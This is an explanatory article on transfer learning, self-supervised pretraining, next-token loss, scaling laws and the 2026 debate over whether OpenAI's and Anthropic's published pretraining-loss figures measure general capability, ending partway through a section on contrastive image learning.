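# Transfer learning and learning without labelled data: what counts as general capability in machine learning

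## Background: labels, pretraining and transfer

Transfer learning uses what a machine learning system learned from one task to help it with another. Self-supervised learning trains a system on unlabelled data. A program hides or alters part of the data, and the system learns to predict the missing part or the alteration. Most current AI systems combine the two. Developers first train a large model on unlabelled text, images or other recordings, a stage called pretraining, and then adapt it to the work they want it to do. Both techniques are decades old, but in the late 2010s developers scaled them up, which widened the range of tasks a single model could do.

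### How a model learns

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. If a person marks a photograph "cat", that word is the photograph's label. The model receives the photograph as a list of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. It combines these numbers with its weights in a series of layers and outputs a probability for each possible answer, such as 0.20 for "cat" and the rest spread over "dog", "fox" and other answers.

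A loss is a number that measures how far the output lies from the label. For classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The training program then works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

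*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. After the shift the same photograph might get a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.39. One such correction achieves almost nothing. Over millions of examples the weights move to values that also work for photographs outside the training set, as long as those resemble the ones inside it.

The layers turn the photograph's pixels into intermediate lists of numbers, called representations, before producing an answer. A representation that separates fur from feathers is useful for more questions than "is this a cat?", so much of the work on transfer concerns representations.

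Supervised learning trains a model on labelled data, and is limited by the need for people to supply the labels. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and looks for structure in the data, for instance by grouping similar photographs. Self-supervised learning also needs no human labels, but it trains the model as if it had them. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes it as using a standard supervised loss, with the supervision coming from the data itself. For example, a program can rotate a photograph by 90 degrees and train the model to identify the rotation. Nobody has to label the photograph, because the program applied the rotation. A program can also remove a photograph's colour and train the model to restore it, or blank out a word in a sentence and train the model to fill it in.

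Definitions of self-supervised learning vary. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) treats it as a special case of unsupervised learning, while *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (2023) notes a broader definition that covers every method without human labels, which makes the two terms equivalent. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates methods that predict a known target from methods that have no target, such as grouping.

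A pretext task is an exercise, such as detecting rotated photographs, used to make a model form useful representations rather than for its own results. *Evolutionary Machine Learning meets Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the model first trains on the pretext task and a second stage then reuses or adjusts its representations for the task of actual interest, called the downstream task, generally with labelled examples. For today's large models, pretraining produces the base model, and all later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training that continues to adjust the model's weights using data for a particular task or behaviour.

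### People in the unlabelled data

Unlabelled data has no answers attached for the training task, but people still shaped it. Someone chose every word of an encyclopaedia article, so when the training program hides one of those words, the correct answer is the word the writer chose. Photographers choose a subject they find worth recording, put it near the middle of the frame and delete the failures, and websites then select from what is left. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, describe people as the ultimate source of the data.

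Training without labels still saves a lot of annotation. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) cites SEER, an image model trained on a billion images, far more than anyone would pay to have annotated by hand. But a physics textbook counts as unlabelled text even where it prints a problem followed by the worked solution, and a model that learns to predict that solution word by word is getting something close to supervised training. Because the data already contains much of what people know, the success of models trained this way is not evidence that a machine can work out that knowledge for itself from raw observation.

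### A definition of transfer

*A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) formally defines transfer learning in terms of domains and tasks. A domain is an input space 𝒳 and a probability distribution P(X), which describes how often each kind of input occurs. A task is an output space 𝒴 and P(Y|X), the probability of each output given the input. The system first learns from a source, with domain D_S and task T_S, and the target has domain D_T and task T_T. Transfer learning aims to use knowledge from the source to improve the learning of the target's predictive function, where D_S ≠ D_T or T_S ≠ T_T. If the domain and task are both the same, the problem is ordinary machine learning.

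Pan and Yang illustrate the definition with document classification, of which spam filtering is a familiar example. Suppose a university has trained a spam filter on its staff's English mail. The inputs record which words occur in a message, and the outputs are "spam" and "not spam". Any of four things can differ when someone else wants to use the filter.

| What differs | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
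| Input space | 𝒳 | The new users write in Croatian, so the words the filter counts are different ones |
| Distribution of inputs | P(X) | A hospital's mail is also in English, but its topics and their proportions are different |
| Output space | 𝒴 | The new users want ten folders in place of two |
| Relation of output to input | P(Y\|X) | A pharmacist wants the circulars about drug prices that the university staff marked as spam |

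These differences call for different remedies. If only P(X) has shifted, which statisticians call covariate shift, the old labels remain correct, and it may be enough to give more weight to old messages that resemble the new ones. The pharmacist's case is harder, because no one can tell from unlabelled mail, however much there is, that this reader wants the circulars. Pan and Yang therefore require some labelled target data when the task changes and the new task is still to predict labels. They require none when the new task is unsupervised, such as grouping similar messages. Their scheme also includes self-taught learning, in which the source has no labels and the target has a few. This was a minor category in 2010, but it has the same structure as pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

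The definition states an aim. To measure whether transfer took place, we have to compare the system's performance on the target with that of a similar system without the source training. Source knowledge can also damage performance on the target, which is called negative transfer. Pan and Yang tabulate results for programs that sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, with one type of product as source and another as target. In ten of the twelve pairings, two transfer methods both beat an ordinary classifier. Both did worse from books to DVDs and from kitchen goods to books. In the latter case, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 66.1% with one method and 68.6% with the other. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) lists two things negative transfer may depend on, how relevant the source is to the target and how well the learner can find the part worth transferring.

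The definition doesn't limit or measure the distance between source and target. Educational psychologists call transfer "near" when the new situation shares many elements with the old one, and "far" when it shares few. Moving the spam filter to a colleague's mailbox is near transfer. It would be much farther transfer if training on spam made a system better at spotting a bad clause in a lease, and farther still if it made the system better at chess. There is no agreed scale, though, and Pan and Yang left how to measure similarity between domains as an open problem.

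People also can't reliably judge how similar two tasks are for a machine. Another of their examples is a program that locates a device inside a building from the strength of WiFi signals. Signal strengths drift with time, so although a person would see the same task in the same building, an ordinary regression model was off by 6.52 metres on average when the data came from a different period. The best transfer method reduced the average error to 2.37 metres.

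### From school subjects to pretrained models

The study of transfer began with schools. Defenders of Latin and mathematics held that these subjects strengthened general faculties such as reasoning and memory, which pupils could then apply to anything. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) measured how well people performed one task, trained them on a related task, and then measured their performance on the first task again. In one experiment, people practised judging the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after every guess. In another, they practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. The gains on rectangles carried over only partly to other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two share identical elements.

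Thorndike and Woodworth's evidence was narrower than their conclusion. Their experiments tested skills closely related to the trained one. They relied mostly on common observation and some preliminary trials for the claim that practice in noticing words would not improve, say, mental arithmetic. They also measured immediate performance, which left open whether training might help someone learn the next skill faster. The phrase "identical elements" can also be interpreted broadly. One subject improved on other shapes as much as on rectangles, apparently through a habit of correcting for a constant tendency to misjudge, and Thorndike and Woodworth counted that habit as an identical element. If such a general habit qualifies, the theory allows quite broad transfer and becomes hard to refute unless someone names the shared elements in advance.

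Work on transfer in neural networks, models made of layers of simple weighted units, began in 1976, when Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi presented a paper at a symposium in Bled, Slovenia. It was in Croatian and few people read it. Most of what English readers know of it comes from Bozinovski's 2020 retrospective, *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*. The network classified letters drawn on a grid of 7 by 5 dots. Whenever it misclassified a letter, the training rule added that letter's pattern of dots to the weights of the correct class.

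In experiments from 1976 to 1978, an untrained network needed twelve corrections to learn E, F and T, while a network that had already learned A, B and T needed three. Earlier training could also slow learning. A and B took two corrections for an untrained network but eight for one that had learned E and F. Later work with whole alphabets showed a practical gain, with a network learning the letters of one computer terminal in 178 trials if it had first learned those of another, compared with 395 if it started untrained. However, Bozinovski reports that only ten of the 26 letters varied in shape among the terminals he used. Most of the target was therefore already in the source, so this is very near transfer, which Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected.

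Researchers returned to the idea in the early 1990s. In *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, Pratt started a target network with weights from a related source network, rescaled according to how useful they seemed for the new task. It learned significantly faster than a network with random starting weights. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained one network on several tasks at once to improve accuracy rather than speed. The tasks shared one hidden layer, the units between input and output, so each could use representations learned for the others. In a simulated driving problem, the main task was to choose a steering direction from a strip of 32 pixels. Training on the same images with eight more outputs, including the number of lanes and the position of the road's edges, cut the steering error by 15.9% relative to the best single-task network, though some of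 the side tasks did not benefit.

Caruana also used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict, from information available before admission, which of them were at low risk. Laboratory results could not serve as inputs, because doctors would not have them yet. He instead trained the network to predict them as extra outputs, which reduced the errors in picking out low-risk patients, significantly at three of the five cut-offs he tried. A separate test showed that irrelevant extra outputs would not have helped as much. This is firmer evidence than the letter experiments, because the extra tasks supplied information about the main task without repeating it. However, the extra tasks all came from the same domain as the main one, and each needed its own labels. For a third problem, locating doorknobs in images from a robot's camera, someone had to label the features of each image by clicking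 on them with a mouse.

According to Bommasani and colleagues, computer vision researchers had pretrained models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for at least a decade, but the cost of annotation limited the benefit in practice. Self-supervised pretraining on text removed that limit because it needs no human labels. Before 2019, on their account, it was one subfield of language processing among others. After BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words, it became the base for the rest, and by 2021 almost all the leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of pretrained models. GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, could do many tasks passably from a written description alone. The drawback of building on shared models is that every adapted system inherits the defects of the model beneath it.

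Bommasani and colleagues named these systems foundation models. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hid the fact that the models were unfinished and needed adapting. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes them as a basis for fine-tuning more than as general problem solvers. Elsewhere, "general-purpose" is now common. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They add that recent gains come increasingly from post-training and that ability remains uneven. For example, systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

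Some predictions about the future of AI require a system that can master almost any task, including tasks nobody prepared it for, and not just a wide variety of tasks. These include predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, and of a superintelligence that outperforms people in nearly every field. A model might be broad because its training data covered many fields. Each new field would then need its own data, and progress in programming would be weak grounds for expecting progress in biology. Or it might be broad because learning in one field improves performance in others, in which case training on a limited set of tasks could yield competence well outside that set. Current systems may do some of both. Experiments on transfer can help show how much each contributes, by measuring how much learning in one field improves performance in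 another and how different the two fields can be.

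## Learning from unlabelled text

Language models learn from unlabelled text by predicting it. During pretraining, a model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers have long used the average error of these predictions, called the pretraining loss, to compare base models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several years of their own figures, which researchers can use to check whether a model that predicts text better is also more capable in general.

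### Predicting the next token

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short strings of characters. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname may be split into four or five.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the next step with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token. The model receives "I really like", and its layers compute a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

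*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.125 and "it" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The true next token is "chocolate", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.125, or 2.079.

To correct the weights, the training program calculates how the loss would change with each score. With softmax, this rate of change is *p* − 1 for the true token and *p* for every other token. The correction therefore raises the score of "chocolate" with a strength of 0.875 and lowers the score of "it" with a strength of 0.2. The program traces these adjustments back through the layers and shifts every weight slightly, by the same rule it would use for a labelled photograph. If the model had already given "chocolate" a probability of 0.99, the weights would barely change.

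The model makes a prediction at every position of a text at once, and its design blocks each position from the tokens that come later. A page of a thousand tokens thus provides about a thousand training examples. The loss for the whole text is the average over its *T* predicted tokens:

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | all earlier tokens)

If the model gave probabilities of 0.5 to "really", 0.25 to "like" and 0.125 to "chocolate", the three losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their mean, 1.386, is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. The perplexity is *e* raised to the power 1.386, which is 4, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Developers compute these figures on held-out text, which they keep out of training, because a model could otherwise reach a low loss by memorising.

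Masked prediction is a variant in which the model fills gaps using the words on both sides. In "I really ___ chocolate", for example, the last word helps narrow down the missing one. BERT, the model that made pretraining standard in language processing, was trained this way. Its training program picked 15% of the tokens and replaced most of them with a blank marker. It swapped a few for random tokens and left a few unchanged, because the marker would not appear in the texts the model processed later. Using context from both sides makes masked prediction good at producing representations for sorting and searching documents, but it is less suited to writing. A next-token model can write by choosing a token, adding it to the input and predicting again, and developers of chatbots and coding systems settled on that method.

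### Prediction and compression

A next-token model also assigns a probability to a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For the three predicted words above, that is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125, or 1/64. If a sender and a receiver both have the model, they can use arithmetic coding to compress the text to −log₂ of its probability in bits, give or take a bit or two. Here that is 6 bits: one for "really", two for "like" and three for "chocolate". Without any model, picking three tokens out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 50 bits.

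The average number of bits per token is the loss in nats divided by ln 2 (a loss of 1.386 nats is 2 bits), so every improvement in prediction shortens the compressed file by a known amount. Conversely, any compressor behaves as if it had assigned higher probabilities to the texts it gives shorter codes.

Compression saves space by exploiting regularities. The easiest to exploit are in spelling and grammar, which even a simple program can use. Any further savings must come from regularities in what the text is about, for example that the capital named in an article on Peru will probably be Lima. This is the main reason to think that a good enough predictor has to learn about the world as well as about words. But the argument does not establish how the model will achieve these savings, because memorising a sentence can save as many bits as working out its content.

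### Tasks that occur inside the text

Predicting text can involve tasks that nobody explicitly set, such as translation. A web page may quote a French sentence and then give it in English, and a language model that can translate the French will predict the English better. Similarly, the token after "17 × 24 =" is easier to predict for a system that can multiply, and the last paragraph of an argument is easier to predict for one that can follow the earlier steps. These tasks are unlabelled and mixed in with other text, and training reinforces whatever improves prediction.

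Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, found sentences paired with their translations in the training text of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model. They had tried to remove pages in languages other than English, and only about 10 megabytes of French were left. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 when translating French into English on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. That was only about a third of the score of the best system then trained without translation pairs, but nobody had trained GPT-2 to translate.

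In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data of PaLM, a large Google model, and found that it accidentally included more than 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages. They then trained smaller models with and without the bilingual text. Removing it made translation substantially worse, though the effect shrank as the models grew. So part of the ability to translate, which had looked like a product of general language learning, came from training directly on translations, even though they were unlabelled. Since the effect was smaller in larger models, they may also learn in a more general way, such as by matching up two languages from how each describes the same things.

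A language model can learn a skill such as arithmetic with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a long multiplication, and a model goes from giving the right answers a probability of 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The loss on those tokens falls by about 6.9, but the average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.0000069. That is too small to see on a chart, so a developer who tracked only the average could miss that the model had learned to multiply.

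### What theory proves

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) proved a link between low loss and success at later tasks, under conditions that limit how widely the result applies. They studied text classification, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and observed that many of these tasks can be written as completions. If someone adds "This movie was" to the end of a review, the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" as the next word indicate which kind of review it is.

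Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because writers are not fully predictable. Call that minimum *H*, the entropy of the text. A real model has a loss of *H* + ε, where ε measures how far its probabilities *q* depart on average from the true ones, *p*. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the total difference between the two, again on average:

Σ |*p*(*w*) − *q*(*w*)| ≤ √(2ε), summed over all words *w*

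A classifier that adds up weighted next-word probabilities must then work nearly as well with the model's probabilities as with the true ones. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora proved that the classifier's extra error grows no faster than the square root of ε, and extended the result to simple classifiers that use the model's internal representations.

ε is an average over all text, but a task may concern only a small part of it. When ε is 0.02, the two sets of probabilities differ by at most 0.2. But suppose that only one context in a thousand resembles a review with a verdict to come. All of the model's excess loss could lie in those contexts, where it would average 20. The limit would then rise to about 6.3, and the theorem would guarantee nothing, because the difference can never exceed 2. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora include a coefficient for this mismatch between the task and the training text.

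Low excess loss guarantees success on suitable tasks, but a model with high excess loss can also succeed, because it can predict most text badly and still do well on the part that a task needs. The theorem covers only tasks that accurate next-word probabilities would solve, so it does not guarantee success on an unsolved mathematical problem when the training text contains nothing like the answer.

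### The early scaling laws

While theory gave only loose guarantees, experiments around 2020 found that the loss itself was surprisingly easy to forecast. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI. As long as neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a power law:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*꜀ / *N*)^0.076

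where *N* is the number of weights and *N*꜀ a constant. Doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase cut it by about 16%. Similar laws held for the amount of data and of computation, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer could train small models, draw a line and estimate the loss of a model that would cost a thousand times as much.

The advice that people took from these laws, to put most of any extra computation into larger models, turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of weights and the number of training tokens *D*:

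*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

DeepMind, a Google laboratory, trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. It later used roughly the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. This difference of 0.05 came with a useful improvement in performance, as Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests.

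The constant 1.69 is an uncertain estimate of the entropy of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original charts and got 1.82.

The scaling laws describe what happens when a developer changes a model's size but keeps the method the same, and methods have since changed a great deal. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has argued that better algorithms have become the main source of progress, so a model's loss is a much better guide to its ability than the amount of computation used to train it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his argument and a disclosure by his co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic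 operations to train. Outsiders had supposed the figure was higher. A forecast based on computation alone would have missed much of that progress.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Developers rarely publish the loss of their best models, because it lets competitors see how their own models compare. In November 2026 OpenAI did so in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It charts the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. All 13 predicted the same test text. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this text as a fixed, held-out snapshot of OpenAI's own code.

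Pachocki links certain levels of loss to abilities. For each level, the table adds the equivalent perplexity and the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the true next token.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
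| below 0.8 (recent models) | below 2.23 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (a forecast) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further major abilities, which he does not name |

From the first ChatGPT to a system that produces new mathematics, the typical probability that the models gave to the next piece of code rose by ten percentage points. Pachocki left two earlier models out of the chart, GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Because of the text they were trained on, their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their other abilities.

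He argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs, mostly bring out what is already there. He therefore treats loss as the natural measure of progress. Tests of particular skills stop being useful as models improve, since the ones that suited GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4, while there is always more text to predict. He concludes that AI developers should agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring what their models do.

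Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. This weakens the table as evidence. He matched abilities to levels after seeing both, for one company's models, in a period when almost everything about those models was improving. Model sizes or training budgets might have lined up with the same abilities. His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 tests the idea only weakly, because he names no ability whose absence would count against it.

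### How fast the loss is falling

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The difference in pace matters for Pachocki's forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest released model on the chart, has a loss of 0.761, so OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and in almost three years at the old rate.

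The earlier line averages over a very uneven period. GPT-4 came months after GPT-3.5 and alone lowered the loss by 0.08. The loss then hardly changed for a long time. It was 0.904 for GPT-4o in 2024 and 0.902 for o3 in 2025. "Seven times faster" therefore compares 2026 with an average of one large drop and a plateau.

In *gw's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the plateau. gw cites public reports that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and suggests that when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of accumulated research took effect together and the company had computing power in reserve for several larger runs. gw is not certain of this, but prefers it until someone offers a better explanation. Pachocki's account is consistent with it. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research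 and investment in computing, and less to AI systems doing the research, though he says they contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. On this view, some of the steep fall comes from the backlog of research taking effect, which cannot go on for long.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on his site thezvi, doubts this but does not rule it out, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small test set makes small differences unreliable, such as the 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, but is less of a problem for the fall in 2026. Every model predicts the same tokens, so an unusually hard file is hard for all of them and largely cancels out of the comparison. A peculiarity of the set that favours newer models would not cancel out, for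 instance if the files use programming tools that became common in training data only recently.

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check on OpenAI's, because they come from different models and different test data. Kaplan (2026) published them in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as a response to Pachocki. 机器之心 reports that the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year, and that an internal model reached 0.225 in November 2026, or about 0.043 a year since April. The two companies use different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026, which suggests the break is not purely an artefact of OpenAI's test set. But it steepens only about twofold, so part of OpenAI's sevenfold change probably comes from the company's own history.

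### Does loss measure intelligence?

Loss can be a poor measure of a model's intelligence. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on the loss chart, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and from the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

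Kaplan makes the same point with numbers from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

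GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. A limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

Pachocki had already listed this among his caveats. He writes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities but does not improve its perplexity. His claim is about the base model, so the fair test is to compare systems with similar post-training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come closest, since neither is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss does have the higher score. Two models are very little evidence, but an older and broader comparison shows the same pattern. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang,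 Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well about thirty openly available language models compressed fresh text. Models that compressed the text better had higher average test scores, with a correlation of about −0.95 between loss and score.

The 2026 figures show how loss relates to ability over time for the best systems, which those thirty models could not show. The two measures have sped up in different periods, and nobody can currently convert a given fall in loss into a given gain in ability. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, places an acceleration in capabilities around the arrival of the first reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but according to 机器之心, METR found no speed-up of similar size in the capabilities index.

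One reason is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Pachocki notes that some of the code is inherently unpredictable, so this floor is above zero. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 29% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.40, but 58% if it is 0.65. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in intelligence. This may well be true, but it makes the loss hard to use as a warning, because a flattening curve could then mean either that progress has slowed or that it has become more consequential.

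The figures also depend on the tokeniser. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with about 100,000 entries, and GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. It is unclear whether OpenAI's chart corrects for the change. A larger vocabulary tends to split a text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 20 on the same 100-byte file. The average loss per token is 0.80 if the file is split into 25 tokens, and 1.00 if it is split into 20. If the chart does not correct for this, every model since GPT-4o looks worse relative to GPT-4 than it is, which could hide some of the progress that seems to be missing before GPT-5.2. The change would not explain the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

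Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes the problem and gives both models in the example the same result. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this for comparisons between companies. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also ran its MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokeniser and got 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can therefore compare their models directly when they share a test set, which partly answers Pachocki's caveat that they use different data. The comparison is limited, though, because two models with the same loss on OpenAI's code may differ widely in medicine or law.

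The most serious weakness, for anyone interested in general capability, is that the test set contains only code. Pachocki chose the internal codebase because OpenAI relies on it most, and copies of private code are also unlikely to appear in training data from the web. But a company can lower a model's loss on code by training it on more code. Raschka expects companies to keep investing in pretraining, and names the share of code in the training mix as one unglamorous choice that may bring further gains. A model improved in this way might be no better, or even slightly worse, at anything other than predicting code. Pachocki accepts that the choice of data can mislead, and suggests that scoring GPT-2, GPT-3 and modern models together on general text would still be informative. OpenAI has not published such a chart.

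Developers can also change a model's reported loss without changing the finished system much, which matters if loss becomes a limit. In 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, a company could raise the figure by changing how it reduces the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, or by adding other training objectives, without harming the model that emerges from reinforcement learning. Customers pay for what a system does and never see its loss, so a worse figure would barely hurt the company. Kaplan still regards loss as an excellent research tool because, within one company that keeps its test data and methods constant, it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

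The published curves also don't show whether a model's breadth comes from varied training data or from transfer between fields. It would be transfer if, for example, adding biology textbooks to the training data lowered the loss on code. But neither company has said how its training data changed from one model to the next.

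## Learning from unlabelled images, video and other sensory data

A language model learns without labels by predicting the next piece of text and comparing its prediction with the actual text. Photographs, video and robot sensor readings also come without labels, but predicting them directly works less well. Researchers therefore developed other training tasks, chiefly contrastive learning, self-distillation, masked autoencoding and prediction in representation space. These have produced image models that rival those trained on labels or captions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that machines will need this kind of learning to reach human-level intelligence.

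### Why pixels are a poor target

A next-token model has a fixed vocabulary, so it can give every option a probability. This is impractical for image patches, because a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, can take 256⁷⁶⁸ forms, a number with 1,850 digits. The simplest alternative is to output one value for each pixel and use the squared distance from the true value as the loss.

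Predicting pixels by minimising squared error goes wrong when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a white ball on a black table is equally likely to roll left or right, and count white as 1 and black as 0. A pixel on the left-hand path will be white half the time. Guessing 0 or 1 for that pixel gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 always gives 0.25. The prediction with the lowest average error therefore shows two grey balls, a picture that never occurs. A language model predicting the direction as a word would instead give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each.

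Modern image and video generators avoid blurry output by learning to produce one sharp possibility at a time, which takes a lot of computation. Much of that computation still goes into detail that hardly matters. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the path of a moving object, which a model can predict, with the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, which it can't. A loss that counts every pixel equally gives the grass more weight than the moving object, because the grass covers more of the picture.

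### Contrastive learning

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method from Google. It trains a model to recognise which two pictures came from the same photograph, without generating any images.

For each photograph in a batch, a program makes two altered copies, called views, by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. An encoder, the network that the developers want to keep, turns each view into a representation of 2,048 numbers. A small extra network condenses these to 128, and the program measures how similar the views are by the angle between their lists. This cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The loss for a matching pair is

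ℓ = −ln [ exp(*s*₊/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ) ]

where *s*₊ is the similarity of the matching pair, the sum runs over the matching view and all the others, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Chen and colleagues called the loss NT-Xent, but it is better known as InfoNCE, the name that *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) uses for it.

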